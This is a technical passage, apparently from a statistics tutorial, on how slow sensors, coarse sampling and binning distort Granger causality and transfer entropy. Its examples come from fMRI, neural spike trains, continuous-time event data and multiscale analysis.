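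## Separate slow sampling from a slow sensor: the case of fMRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become active, more oxygenated blood flows in. This response lags the neurons' activity by seconds and lasts 20 to 30 seconds. Lin, Ahveninen and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing fMRI Sampling Rate Improves Granger Causality Estimates*, note that Granger analyses typically use one brain image every 1 to 2 seconds. Signals take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to travel between brain regions.

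An fMRI record therefore distorts neural activity twice. The blood response acts as a slow sensor, or filter, so each value mixes neural activity from many earlier moments. The scanner then skip-samples the result. Many researchers suspected that the filter alone would ruin a Granger analysis, because the blood response peaks sooner in some regions than in others. A cause with a slow blood response could then seem to follow its effect.

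### Why a slow sensor can be harmless

In the first section's example, X is white noise with variance 1 and drives Y after one step, with F equal to 0.693 nats. Suppose that X has a slow sensor with reading r:

r(t) = 1.8r(t−1) − 0.81r(t−2) + X(t)

A single pulse in X produces a reading that peaks eight or nine steps later, long after Y has reacted. But rearranging the equation gives

X(t) = r(t) − 1.8r(t−1) + 0.81r(t−2)

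Three readings are enough to recover X exactly. The sensor's past therefore contains the same information as X's past, and F from X to Y is still 0.693 nats.

A slow sensor on Y doesn't distort Granger causality either. Its reading is a fixed weight times the current Y, plus terms that depend on earlier values, which can be recovered from past readings. The error in predicting the reading is therefore that weight times the error in predicting Y. Both error variances change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

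This works for any minimum-phase filter, meaning a stable filter that uses only present and past values and has an inverse with the same two properties. Barnett and Seth (2011), in *Behaviour of Granger causality under filtering*, developed the argument from Geweke's work. The argument requires a separate filter for each series, because a filter that mixes the series can create false links.

A pure delay is not minimum-phase, because undoing it requires future readings. A sensor whose reading first moves the wrong way may not be minimum-phase either. If the reading is r(t) = −0.2Y(t) + Y(t−1), then Y(t) = 5Y(t−1) − 5r(t), so any error in the estimate of Y grows fivefold at every step.

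Solo (2015), in *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures*, proved that filters of this kind generally change Granger causality unless both series share the part of the filter that cannot be undone. For example, delaying both series by two seconds changes nothing, but delaying only one can create a false direction of causality.

### Noise, short histories and longer horizons

The invariance assumes perfect readings. The reading r in the example has a variance of about 264, compared with 1 for X. If measurement noise adds 1% to that variance, recovering X with the three-term formula gives an error variance of 12.9, far more than the variance of X itself. A better estimator would reduce the error, but it still couldn't recover most of X's step-by-step variation. Anderson and colleagues showed that noise on the target can also create a false link.

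Filtering also increases the number of lags that the regression needs. *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?* (Wen, Rangarajan and Ding, 2013) reports simulations in which the regression needed one lag for the neural signals, but 15 to 17 after the same signals passed through a standard blood response. A short recording may not have enough data to estimate that many.

The invariance also holds only for predictions one native step ahead. Barnett and Seth showed that it fails at longer horizons, and a slow scanner forces a long horizon. Suppose the sensor for Y in the example reads Y(t) − 0.5Y(t−1). This filter is minimum-phase, so F remains 0.693 nats when every value is recorded. But the reading equals X(t−1) + n(t), which is uncorrelated with earlier readings. If the recording keeps only every second value, X(t−1) is missing and F is zero, whereas the same subsampling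 without the filter left F at 0.105 nats.

Filtering and skipping samples can also create a false link together, even when each is harmless alone. Let Y be a first-order series with coefficient 0.8 and noise variance 1, and let X be an almost noiseless copy of Y that does not influence Y. The sensor on X is instantaneous, but the one on Y measures Y(t) + 0.5Y(t−1).

| Recording | False F(X→Y), in nats |
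|---|---|
| No filter, every value | 0 |
| Filter on Y, every value | 0 |
| No filter, every second value | 0 |
| Filter on Y, every second value | 0.037 |

In the last row, the sparse readings no longer determine Y exactly, and X supplies the missing information about Y. A minimum-phase filter therefore doesn't rule out false links in an instrument's sampled output.

### Is the blood response minimum-phase?

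*Minimum-phase property of the hemodynamic response function, and implications for Granger Causality* (Novelli, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) tests several standard models of the blood response in continuous time, where a filter's transfer function is a ratio of two polynomials in a variable s. The filter is minimum-phase if all the roots of the numerator (the zeros) and of the denominator (the poles) have negative real parts.

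The "canonical" response in SPM12, a widely used analysis package, passes this test. All of its poles are at −1, and its ten zeros lie on a circle of radius 0.84 around −1. It still passed when Novelli and colleagues varied its parameters by up to 4 in either direction.

SPM12's default biophysical model, which Stephan and colleagues published in 2007, has a stricter condition for being minimum-phase. The ratio of signal from inside blood vessels to signal from the surrounding tissue must exceed 1.27, while the usual prior value is 1. Novelli and colleagues call values above 1.27 physiologically plausible, which seems generous because they list a range of 0.13 to 1.32 for the same ratio in a 2015 model by Havlicek and colleagues. The 2015 model is minimum-phase if either this ratio or the time that blood takes to pass through the tissue is large enough.

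In both models, the condition fails when the response dips briefly before its main rise. Researchers have long debated whether real blood responses have this dip.

However, crossing the threshold does not cause a sudden failure. With the ratio at 1 and the other parameters at their usual values, Novelli and colleagues' formula for the Stephan model puts the zero at about +14 per second. For slow fluctuations, the part of the filter that cannot be undone acts like an extra delay of 2/14, or about 0.14 seconds. At a ratio of 1.2, the extra delay is only about 0.03 seconds. A delay shared by all regions is harmless, so only differences between regions matter. Even 0.14 seconds is short compared with a two-second scan interval, but it is longer than many neural delays.

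Solo reached the opposite conclusion about a measured response from the motor cortex, which Gary Glover published in 1999. Solo classed it as non-minimum-phase because one of its zeros had a magnitude above 1, but that criterion applies to discrete time. In continuous time, the same formula has no zeros with positive real parts, so it passes Novelli and colleagues' test.

The time step explains the difference. At one-second steps, the blood response begins with weights of 0.012, 0.153 and 0.468. Recovering the neural signal requires dividing by the small first weight at each step, and errors grow about ninefold each time. The continuous blood response doesn't have this problem, so Solo's result is better evidence against coarse time steps than against the blood response.

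Passing the continuous-time test is only modestly reassuring in practice. The canonical hemodynamic response weakens a 1 Hz fluctuation about 55,000 times more than a very slow one. The inverse filter restores it in theory, but any realistic measurement noise would obscure it before the filter could be applied.

The journal version, *Minimum-Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function, and Implications for Granger Causality* (Novelli, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), covers three biophysical models. The 2023 version already included a warning that slow sampling might create false links even if the blood response does not.

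### What Solo found about slow sampling

Solo's other main result concerns strong Granger causality, in which the predictor may use the source's present value as well as its past. Solo argues that skip sampling cannot create strong causality where there was none, but can create the weak form, which uses only the past. If this were right, finding neither lagged nor same-time dependence in the full data would guarantee that no spurious influence appears in the sparse data.

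The weak half is correct, but the strong half is not true in general. Consider

X(t) = e(t) + 0.5e(t−3)

Y(t) = e(t−1) + n(t)

where e and n are independent white noises with variance 1. When every value is recorded, X's own past reveals all the earlier values of e. Neither Y's past nor its present adds anything, so Y causes X in neither sense. If only every second value is kept, X's record contains no usable information about e(t−3), but Y(t−2) does. F from Y to X becomes ln(1.25/1.125), or 0.105 nats.

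Solo's proof assumes that the information about X's state that the sparse record misses is unrelated to later errors in predicting X. But the missed information often causes those errors, and Y may contain it. The counterexample from Anderson and colleagues works because this assumption fails. The strong claim fails even for first-order VARs. If X depends on its own past and drives Y, keeping every second value creates same-time dependence between them, so Y's present value helps predict X's. Only the lagged influence from Y to X is sure to stay absent.

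Solo also calculated F exactly for four pairs of series. Each cell in the table gives F from Y to X, then F from X to Y, in nats.

| Pair | Every value | Every 2nd | Every 10th | Every 40th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.376 / 0.198 | 1.657 / 0.253 | 0.551 / 0.293 | 0.014 / 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.930 / 1.048 | 0.879 / 1.824 | 0.418 / 0.751 | 0.013 / 0.016 |
| 3 | 1.487 / 1.685 | 0.051 / 0.167 | 0.038 / 0.289 | 0.009 / 0.125 |
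| 4 | 0.023 / 2.937 | 0.284 / 2.384 | 0.309 / 0.372 | 0.168 / 0.178 |

In the third pair, two nearly equal influences come to look almost one-way, while in the fourth, an almost one-way influence comes to look mutual. If the native step is 50 milliseconds, keeping every 40th value matches a two-second scan interval.

Solo concludes that fMRI cannot reveal which neurons drive which. The table is good evidence that relative strengths in slow data are unreliable. It is weaker evidence about false links, because both influences exist in all four pairs. The pairs are also first-order VARs, so skipping samples could not have created a lagged link where none existed. The examples also omit the blood response, which acts as a slow filter, and such filters can sometimes preserve information that slow sampling would otherwise lose.

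### What simulated scans recover

Seth, Chorley and Barnett (2013) tested how the blood response affects Granger causality, both in theory and in simulations. Granger causality gave correct results despite many kinds of change in the response, including in its time to peak. This fits the argument above, since a late peak is harmless if the response starts promptly and the recording is fast and clean.

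Slow sampling is harder to overcome. *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* (2014) tested a method that models the blood response directly. Differences in that response between regions did not harm the results when the method was given each region's true response, but it could still infer the wrong direction after downsampling. The paper cites Seth and colleagues, among others, for the same problem with ordinary Granger causality.

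*The impact of hemodynamic variability and signal mixing on the identifiability of effective connectivity structures in BOLD fMRI* (2017) reached a similar conclusion with neural delays of 50 milliseconds. At a scan interval of 0.7 seconds, accuracy had an upper limit even if the analyst could remove the blood response perfectly.

Other simulations are more encouraging. *Effect of Hemodynamic Variability on Granger Causality Analysis of fMRI* (Deshpande, Sathian and Hu, 2009) studied how regional differences in the blood response affect sensitivity to neural influences. *Effect of HRF Spatial Variability on the Accuracy of Multivariate Granger Causal Networks* (Deshpande and Hu) reported a related simulation of several regions, in which accuracy was well above chance and reached 90% under favourable conditions, including low measurement noise and a scan interval below two seconds. This is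 compatible with the results of Seth and colleagues, because both depend on fast, clean data.

Wen and colleagues asked whether a stronger neural influence produces a larger F in the scans. Experimenters often want to know this because they compare the same connection under different conditions. In the simulations, X drove Y at a native step of 50 milliseconds, and each series had a coefficient of 0.8 on its own past. Each experiment used ten coupling strengths. They passed 3,000 seconds of data through the canonical blood response, kept one value every two seconds and added 20% noise.

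The filter alone left F almost unchanged and created no false link, as the theory predicts. Sampling and noise then reduced F in the true direction and created a false influence in the opposite direction. F in the true direction still rose significantly with coupling strength in 95% of experiments, at the 1% significance level, whereas the false influence tracked coupling strength in only 1%.

This success probably depends on the blood response. If the scanner sampled the neural signals directly every two seconds, F would be below 0.000004 nats at any coupling strength, and an analyst would need around a million scans to detect it, while Wen and colleagues had 1,500. They suggest that the blood response helps by stretching fast neural activity over several seconds, so that some of it survives until the next scan.

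Detection was worse when the two regions influenced each other, with F tracking the true strength in 50% of experiments. That rate fell to 27.5% when the timing of the blood response differed randomly between regions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, and F tracked the opposite influence in 8%. Shifting the series to correct for known timing differences raised the first rate to 37% and lowered the second to 2%.

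So changes in F may be informative even when a single F is not, but only if only the coupling changes between conditions. A task that makes the source region more variable can raise F without strengthening the connection, as Barrett and Barnett's distinction between effect and mechanism implies. A drug that alters blood flow could also change F by changing the hemodynamic filter. Wen and colleagues varied only the coupling, so their results do not cover either case.

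### Faster scanners and the blood's own timing

Lin and colleagues tested faster sampling in 23 volunteers, who pressed a button when a pattern appeared on a screen. In this task, information should flow mainly from visual to motor areas. They used a fast scanning method to record the whole brain every 0.1 seconds, then thinned the data. They compared five regions in each hemisphere, 20 pairs in all, and tested whether F was larger in one direction than the other.

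| Scan interval (s) | Pairs with a significant dominant direction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 20 |
| 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 | 0 of 20 |

All 12 directions were plausible, running from the visual or parietal cortex towards regions more directly involved in movement. The loss at longer intervals wasn't just due to having fewer observations, because the two-second data still showed no significant direction after Lin and colleagues interpolated the thinned data back to the original length. An ordinary scan of 13 people at two-second intervals also showed no dominant direction between the visual and motor areas.

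Faster sampling changed the result, but the result may not reflect neural activity. At 0.1 seconds, F was significant in both directions for every pair, so the conclusion depends entirely on the difference between the two directions. The motor cortex's blood response reached half its peak 0.7 seconds after the visual cortex's. People pressed the button within 0.4 seconds on average, so neural timing can explain at most 0.4 seconds of that lag. Blood vessels probably cause some of the remaining lag, which happens to be in the expected direction here. A task in which motor activity comes first would be a stronger test.

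Blood can also produce directed dependence without any neural influence. Webb, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, mapped Granger causality across seven tasks. The apparent sources lay in areas supplied by the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain, and the apparent targets were near large veins and at the brain's outer edge.

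A fluctuation in the blood that reaches one region before another would explain this pattern. The fluctuation is a common cause with unequal delays, like the unrecorded series W in the section on same-time dependence. Webb and colleagues stress that this problem is separate from regional differences in the blood response, so correcting those differences wouldn't remove it. Faster sampling could make the fluctuation easier to mistake for neural communication.

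### Tell a filter problem from a sampling problem

Other instruments can also combine a slow sensor with slow sampling. A thermometer in a thick casing responds slowly, and its logger might store only one reading a minute. The first check is to give every sensor the same input at the same moment, for instance by putting all the thermometers in one warm bath. If one reading then leads another, the lead comes from the sensors. A sensor's distortion is probably correctable if its response rises gradually from the start, but an initial pause or dip suggests that it may not be.

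Breath holding offers a rough way to estimate regional timing differences in fMRI. It raises carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels across the brain. Li, Yousefi and colleagues measured and corrected these differences this way in *Correction of hemodynamic latency based on breath holding improves Granger causality*. An analyst can repeat the Granger analysis with a range of time shifts that covers the uncertainty in this measurement. If the dominant direction changes within that range, the data do not establish which direction dominates.

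Where possible, the analyst should also swap the sensors and check whether the measured direction reverses. If it does, the direction comes from the filter. An experimenter can't swap the blood vessels of two brain regions, but can compare tasks that should send information in opposite directions between them. If the measured direction is the same in both tasks, blood flow is a likely explanation.

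An analyst can test for a sampling problem by dropping samples from the most finely sampled record available, as Lin and colleagues did. This lengthens the sampling interval without changing the sensor. If the result changes sharply when the interval doubles, the original interval may already have been long enough to distort it. A stable result is more reassuring, but this test cannot show what would happen at intervals shorter than the original.

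The most informative check is to simulate a plausible native process without the suspected link and pass it through the filter alone, the sampling alone, and both together. The analyst runs each version first without measurement noise and then with a realistic amount. If the link appears with the filter alone, the sensors need correcting. If it appears with sampling alone, only finer data or a model of the native process can help. If it appears only with both, as in the 0.037-nat example, either a faster sensor or faster sampling would remove it.

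## Measure events in continuous time instead of bins

Some data are lists of event times, such as when a neuron fires, a trader buys shares or someone posts a message. To compute transfer entropy from such a list, analysts usually divide time into bins, write 1 for a bin that contains an event and 0 for an empty one, and treat the result as an ordinary time series. The bin width then acts as a sampling interval. Unlike with an fMRI scan interval, analysts choose the bin width after the recording, and they can avoid binning altogether.

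### Why transfer entropy per bin depends on the bin

Suppose a source randomly enters either a high or a low state at the start of every millisecond. The target fires 10 events per second while the source is high and 2 while it is low. Because the source's state is redrawn every millisecond, the target's own past contains almost no information about the current state. The best prediction from that past alone is therefore always about 6 events per second.

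The table gives the transfer entropy computed from the source's state at the start of each bin and whether the target fires during the bin.

| Bin width (ms) | Nats per bin | Nats per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000145 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.00145 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.00013 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The first two rows describe the same influence, captured equally well, but the values per bin differ by a factor of ten because the longer bin has ten times as long to collect information. Dividing by the bin width removes the difference. Spinney, Prokopenko and Lizier (2017), in *Transfer entropy in continuous time*, define the transfer entropy rate as the limit of this ratio:

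R(X→Y) = limit of T(X→Y) / Δ as the bin width Δ goes to zero

T is the transfer entropy per bin, with histories that cover a fixed span of time rather than a fixed number of bins. R is in nats per second. Integrating it over an interval gives the total transfer entropy for that interval, in nats. If the influence in the example lasted only for the first 4 seconds of a 10-second recording, the total would be about 5.8 nats and the average rate over the full recording would be about 0.58 nats per second.

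Spinney and colleagues argue that transfer entropy is always a total accumulated over a time interval, even in discrete time, where the interval is usually one step. They compare it to work and heat in physics, which also accumulate along a path and have no value at a single instant.

They also point out that earlier studies generally did not divide by Δ, and they use this division to derive a check. If the bins are fine enough, halving their width should halve the transfer entropy per bin. Passing this test is necessary but does not prove that the width is right. The model with a 30-millisecond delay passes it at short intervals, where its Granger causality of 1/24 nat per millisecond corresponds to a transfer entropy rate of 1/48 nat per millisecond.

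The last two rows of the table fail the test badly. With 10 ms bins, the recorded state controls only the first of the ten milliseconds in which the target might fire, and the record omits the other nine states. Less than 1% of the rate remains. A longer history doesn't help, because the earlier states are independent of the missing ones. If the analyst averages the source over each bin instead, transfer entropy is exactly zero at 10 ms and 100 ms, and the whole influence appears as same-time dependence.

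### When the rate is infinite

Transfer entropy divided by the bin width does not always converge as the bins shrink. Suppose the source produces random events averaging one per second, and the target repeats each of them exactly 10 ms later. The binned rate is then 5.6 nats per second with 10 ms bins, 7.9 with 1 ms bins and 10.2 with 0.1 ms bins. Each tenfold reduction in bin width adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The rate keeps growing because the source determines the exact time of the next target event, and specifying an exact time on a continuous scale takes infinite information.

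Spinney and colleagues have a more realistic version, a model of two neurons in which each source spike causes a target spike with probability a, at some point in the following τ seconds. After a spike, each neuron rests for at least τ seconds. If source spikes are rare, with rate s, the transfer entropy rate is approximately

R = a·s·ln[ −ln(1 − a) / (a·s·τ) ]

With one source spike per second and a = 0.5, R is 2.5 nats per second for a window of 10 ms and 3.6 for a window of 1 ms. R diverges as the window shrinks to zero or as a approaches 1. The timing of real neurons varies somewhat, so their rates are finite, but a link can have a high rate simply because its timing varies little, even if it triggers no more target spikes than a link with looser timing.

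Spinney and colleagues qualify their limit with "where this limit exists". *A Development of Continuous-Time Transfer Entropy* (Cooper and Edgar, 2019) gives conditions under which it does. It constructs two probability distributions over the target's path through an interval, one that uses the source's history and one that does not. The total transfer entropy is the average log ratio of the two. The main theorem assumes, among other things, that the divergence between the binned versions of these distributions stays below a fixed bound as the bins shrink. Under these assumptions, the sum of the bins' transfer entropies converges to the continuous-time total if and only if that total is finite.

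This gives binned estimates a clear value to approximate, at least for processes that meet the conditions. Cooper and Edgar also prove, under similar conditions, that the transfer entropy rate between two stationary processes is constant, which Spinney and colleagues had stated without proof.

In Cooper and Edgar's worked example, the target is a running count of random events, and the source shows the count that the target will reach a fixed time later. They require the source history to be shorter than this lead. A longer history would give the predictor the exact time of the target's next event, and the total would be infinite, as with the delayed copy. They leave open which other processes meet their conditions, and they offer no practical way to measure the rate.

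### The formula for events

For events, one can take the limit by hand. Let λ(t) be the target's event rate at time t as predicted from its own history, and λ′(t) the rate predicted from both histories. A very short bin of width Δ contains an event with probability λ′Δ, and an event contributes

ln(λ′Δ / λΔ) = ln(λ′ / λ)

to the transfer entropy. The bin is empty with probability 1 − λ′Δ, and an empty bin contributes

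ln[ (1 − λ′Δ) / (1 − λΔ) ] ≈ (λ − λ′)Δ

Empty bins are far more common, so their small contributions could add up. But they cancel on average, because λ is the average of λ′ over all the source histories that are compatible with the target's own past. Only the events remain:

R(X→Y) = (1/L) × the sum of ln(λ′ / λ) over all target events

where L is the length of a long recording. The bin width has disappeared, and the analyst needs the two predicted rates only at the moments when the target fires.

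In the example, λ is 6 and λ′ is 10 or 2. The target fires 5 times per second on average in the high state, counting over the whole recording, and once per second in the low state. So

R = 5·ln(10/6) + 1·ln(2/6) = 2.554 − 1.099 = 1.456 nats per second

or about 0.0015 nats per 1 ms bin. (The table's 1.45 is slightly lower. With 1 ms bins, the small loss comes from the bin width, and with 0.1 ms bins it comes mainly from the little that a target event reveals about the rest of its millisecond.)

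In each state, the two terms have opposite signs. An event in the high state contributes +0.51 nats because the source's state made it more likely than the target's past alone did. An event in the low state contributes −1.10 nats because the source's state made it less likely. Between events, the running total falls at 4 nats per second in the high state, because an expected event has not occurred, and rises at 4 nats per second in the low state. These drifts cancel over time but not within a short recording. Because the running total jumps at every target event, Spinney and colleagues conclude that a rate for one moment of one recording may not exist, even when the average rate does.

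### Estimating the rate from time stamps

An analyst with real data doesn't know λ or λ′. Estimating them from bins requires a separate probability for every pattern of past bins. Spinney and colleagues consider 200 ms of history for each of two neurons at 1 ms resolution. Including the current bin, that makes 401 zeros and ones, or about 5 × 10¹²⁰ possible patterns, which is far too many to estimate. Wider bins reduce the number of patterns but blur the timing, and shorter histories miss slow effects.

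Shorten, Spinney and Lizier (2021), in *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, describe history by the intervals between events instead. Two or three numbers can then cover a long quiet period and still be accurate to a fraction of a millisecond. Their method also avoids estimating the event rates directly. By Bayes' rule, the rate that follows a history h is

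λ′(h) = average event rate × (density of h just before target events) / (density of h at arbitrary times)

In the example, the source is high at 5/6 of target events but only half of the time. The ratio is 5/6 divided by 1/2, or 10/6, which is exactly the ratio λ′/λ in the formula. The general procedure has five steps:

1. At each target event, record the last few intervals between target events and the time back to the most recent source events.
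2. Place random sample points along the recording, and record the same intervals at each of them.
3. Estimate how densely the event histories and the random-time histories cluster around each event's history. The method does this from the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, since neighbours are close where histories are common.
4. Repeat the comparison with the target's intervals alone, which gives λ in place of λ′.
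5. Average the log ratio of the two results over the target events, and multiply by the average event rate.

To account for a third process, the analyst adds that process's intervals to the history in both comparisons. Shorten and colleagues combine the nearest-neighbour estimates so that much of their bias cancels, and prove that the result converges to the true rate as the amount of data grows.

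### How it compares with binning

Their first test used pairs of independent random event sequences, for which the true transfer entropy rate is zero. The continuous-time estimates had very little bias, even with short records. They varied widely when k was 1 but much less when k was 5. The binned estimates varied little but were far too high in short records, and fell towards zero only as the number of events grew.

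In the second test, the target's event rate rose from 0.5 after a source event, peaked half a time unit later at about 5.5, then returned to 0.5. The true transfer entropy rate is 0.508 nats per time unit. The new estimator converged close to this value when the history included two or three past target events, but settled slightly too high with only one, as usually happens when the target history is short.

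With more data, the binned estimator settled at about half the true rate when bins were 0.2 time units wide. With bins of 0.1, it still had not converged after a million target events, and it was not approaching the true value. Shorten and colleagues could not use finer bins because too many history patterns would have had too few examples.

The third test checked for false positives. A "mother" process produced an event roughly once per time unit. One "daughter" process copied each event about 0.25 units later and a second did so about 0.5 units later, each with its own random timing error. The first daughter did not influence the second, but its events reliably came first. Conditioning on the mother should reduce the transfer entropy between the daughters to zero.

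A significance test has to compare the estimate with estimates from data that have no link from source to target. The usual method creates these data by shifting the source in time by a large amount. This also breaks the source's connection with the mother process, so the shifted data differ from the real data even when there is no link. Shorten and colleagues instead exchange source histories only between moments when the other histories were similar, which preserves that connection.

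In ten runs of each case, their method always detected the real link from the mother to the second daughter, and its p-values for the absent link were spread over a broad range, as they should be. The binned estimator with time shifts gave p-values indistinguishable from zero for both links in every run.

Time shifts were not the only cause of the false link. The binned estimator gave identical results when Shorten and colleagues replaced the shifts with a version of their own exchange method. A likely reason is that binning records the mother's event times imprecisely. The bins were 0.05 time units wide, as large as the standard deviation of the daughters' timing errors. The first daughter's timing therefore contains some information about where in its bin the mother's event fell, which helps predict the second daughter. In a rough calculation, this contributes 0.003 nats per event, which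 is tiny but easy to detect over tens of thousands of events. If this explanation is right, even a perfect estimator would find a false link in the binned data.

Shorten and colleagues obtained similar results for a simulated circuit based on the neurons that control a crustacean's stomach. Their continuous-time estimator distinguished real links from absent ones despite strong correlations, but the binned estimator did not. An earlier Granger method was already known to fail on this circuit.

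The estimator's developers ran all of these tests, using simulations in which every relevant process is recorded. The tests are strong evidence that binning can fail badly when event times are precise, but weaker evidence about how well the new method works on real recordings. Neuroscientists have since applied it to larger networks. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons* (2025) uses it for all of its transfer entropy estimates. *Early lock-in of structured and specialised information flows during neural development* (2022) applies the continuous-time formula to neurons growing in a dish. It also describes an earlier binned study of such cultures in which the hubs of the inferred network appeared only at certain timescales, so a neuron's apparent importance can depend on the bin width.

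### Local independence

Statisticians have a matching definition of non-influence for events, called local independence. Y is locally independent of X, given a set of other recorded processes, if adding X's history to the histories of Y and those processes never changes Y's predicted event rate. In *Graphical models for marked point processes based on local independence* (2008), Vanessa Didelez uses this definition to build graphs, drawing an arrow from X to Y unless Y is locally independent of X given all the other processes in the graph.

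In the formula for events, local independence means that λ′ equals λ at all times, which makes the transfer entropy rate zero. The converse also holds. Because λ − λ′ averages to zero, R is the average of

λ′ ln(λ′ / λ) − λ′ + λ

This expression is never negative and equals zero only when λ′ = λ. Given complete histories, a zero rate therefore implies local independence. When Shorten and colleagues test whether the rate is zero, they are testing for an arrow in the graph.

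Local independence is directional, since Y can be locally independent of X while X depends on Y. The graphs may also contain loops. For example, two neurons that excite each other have an arrow in each direction, and each arrow describes how one neuron's past changes the other's present firing rate. Methods for same-time links usually have to rule out such loops.

Local independence, like Granger's original definition, depends on which processes are recorded. The second daughter is locally independent of the first given the mother's history, but not without it.

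### What continuous time cannot fix

An analyst who leaves out the mother will find a transfer entropy of roughly 0.3 nats per event from the first daughter to the second. This link is false, and as with any unrecorded common cause, a better estimator or a more accurate clock will not remove it. Removing it requires recording the mother or intervening on the first daughter.

Time stamps also have limited resolution. If a logger rounded the target's event times to 10 ms in the example with the high and low states, at most about 0.14 of the 1.46 nats per second would remain, even with the source's state known for every millisecond. This is because each event could have occurred in any of ten milliseconds, each with its own source state. Rounding also creates ties, in which two events share a time stamp and their order is lost. Adding a small random offset breaks the ties so that the software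 accepts the data, but the resulting order is random.

Continuous time may offer little advantage over bins if the recording is much coarser than the event times. Shorten and colleagues give the example of calcium imaging, which usually records neurons only 1 to 10 times a second. Bins about as wide as the interval between samples lose little of the recorded information, and a few of them cover a reasonable history. The case for continuous time is much stronger with electrode arrays, which can sample more than 70,000 times a second. For event logs from AI agents, the choice likewise depends on how accurately the software timestamps each event.

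Short records remain a problem because the formula has one term per target event. A target with 20 events in a day provides 20 terms, however accurate the clock is. Shorten and colleagues used at least 100 target events in their simplest tests and 50,000 in the test with the mother process. Exchanging histories between similar moments is also harder in a short record, which has few such moments. As with regularly sampled data, simulating a plausible link shows whether the test could have detected it, if the simulation has the same number of target events and the same rounding of time stamps as the data.

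## Compute information flow at several timescales

A system can have fast and slow influences that run in opposite directions. Suppose a slow fluctuation in X drives Y, while a fast oscillation in Y drives X. Computing F once, at a fine time step, will mostly show Y driving X. Computing it from a coarser record of the same system may show the reverse, and each result is correct for the data used.

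Faes, Nollo and colleagues (2017), in *Multiscale Granger Causality*, simulated such a pair. X was the sum of a slow driver and a fast follower, and Y was the sum of a fast driver and a slow follower. The fast driver had a cycle of about 13 steps, and the slow one had a cycle of about 70. They calculated F in both directions at scales from 1 to 15, where the scale k is the number of native steps per recorded value. In 100 simulated records of 1,000 points, F from Y to X peaked at a scale of 2. F from X to Y appeared at longer scales, with peaks at 4 and 8. Plotting F against scale therefore shows both influences, while F at any single scale mostly shows one.

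### How to calculate the curve

The method fits one model to the finest data and works out what coarser records of that model would give.

1. Fit an ordinary VAR with p lags to the finest data.
2. Choose a scale k and smooth every series with the same low-pass filter, a weighted sum of the present value and the last q values that weakens fast fluctuations. The cut-off is a period of 2k steps, the shortest that a record with one value every k steps can represent.
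3. Smoothing adds moving-average terms, so rewrite the smoothed series as a state-space model, in which a hidden state z(t) holds the last p smoothed values and the last q errors:

   z(t+1) = A z(t) + K e(t)

   smoothed v(t) = C z(t) + b₀ e(t)

The matrices A, K and C follow from the VAR coefficients and the filter weights, and b₀ is the filter's first weight.
4. Keep every k-th value. As in a skip-sampled VAR, Aᵏ replaces A and the errors between recorded values combine into a new noise term, whose covariance Solo derived.
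5. Solve the discrete algebraic Riccati equation, which gives the Kalman filter's long-run error variance when the filter observes every recorded series. Then remove the source from the observed series and solve again. Compute F from the target's two error variances.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at each scale.

One of the simulations in Faes and colleagues is simple enough to solve by hand if we leave out the filter:

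X(t) = 0.5X(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = 0.5X(t−2) + noise

Both noises have variance 1, and the part of Y that comes from X has variance 1/3. Let P be the error variance when we predict that part from Y's recorded past. The Riccati equation is then

P = c²·P/(P + 1) + (1 − c²)/3, with c = 0.5ᵏ

Observing a Y value reduces the uncertainty from P to P/(P + 1). Between that value and the next recorded one, decay multiplies the remaining uncertainty by c² and new noise adds (1 − c²)/3. The error variance for Y itself is P + 1.

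| Scale k | Y from own past | Y from both pasts | F(X→Y), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.309 | 1.000 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 1.328 | 1.000 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 1.332 | 1.250 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1.313 | 0.016 |

F peaks where the scale equals the delay. Keeping every third value raised F in the earlier pair with a three-step delay for the same reason. With the filter included, Faes and colleagues also found a peak at scale 2. In another pair, with a delay of two steps in one direction and seven in the other, F peaked at scales 2 and 7.

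A peak at a long scale can therefore come from a long delay or from a slow rhythm. The pair with fast and slow drivers is an example of the second case, since every influence arrived after a single step. The fitted VAR helps separate the two cases, because a seven-step delay appears as a coefficient at lag 7. Peaks can also fall at fractions of the delay, as they did at 11 and 16 ms in the model with a 30 ms delay.

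### Why not refit a VAR at each scale?

Running an ordinary Granger test on smoothed and thinned data is simpler but works poorly. Barnett and Seth (2015), in *Granger causality for state space models*, attribute this to the moving-average terms in coarse data, which can take many autoregressive lags to approximate. For v(t) = e(t) + 0.8e(t−1), the autoregressive coefficients shrink by only a fifth per lag, and the tenth is still about 0.11 in size. A short VAR leaves out real dependence on the past, while a long one has so many coefficients that the estimate of F becomes biased and the test loses power. With two series, a VAR with 20 lags has 80 coefficients, whereas a state-space model with four hidden variables has 16 free parameters.

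The own-past regression has this problem even when the full data follow a short VAR. Y in the table depends on a single past value of X, but predicting Y from its own past alone takes infinitely many lags. Fitting the two regressions separately can also produce negative values when the analyst breaks F down by frequency. The state-space method avoids this by deriving both error variances from one fitted model.

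Barnett and Seth compared state-space and VAR estimates on a pair of time series with a true F of 0.02 nats, using 10,000 simulated records of 1,000 steps. They passed the records through filters that added as many as ten moving-average terms. As the filters got longer, the state-space estimates lost accuracy and power more slowly than the VAR estimates. They conclude that state-space models should be the default for linear Granger causality.

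Significance testing is less convenient with state-space models. Solo states that when the true F is zero, its estimates follow a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Barnett and Seth tried a chi-squared distribution with a different number of degrees of freedom, and it often fitted badly even for quite long series. They recommend permuting or resampling the data instead.

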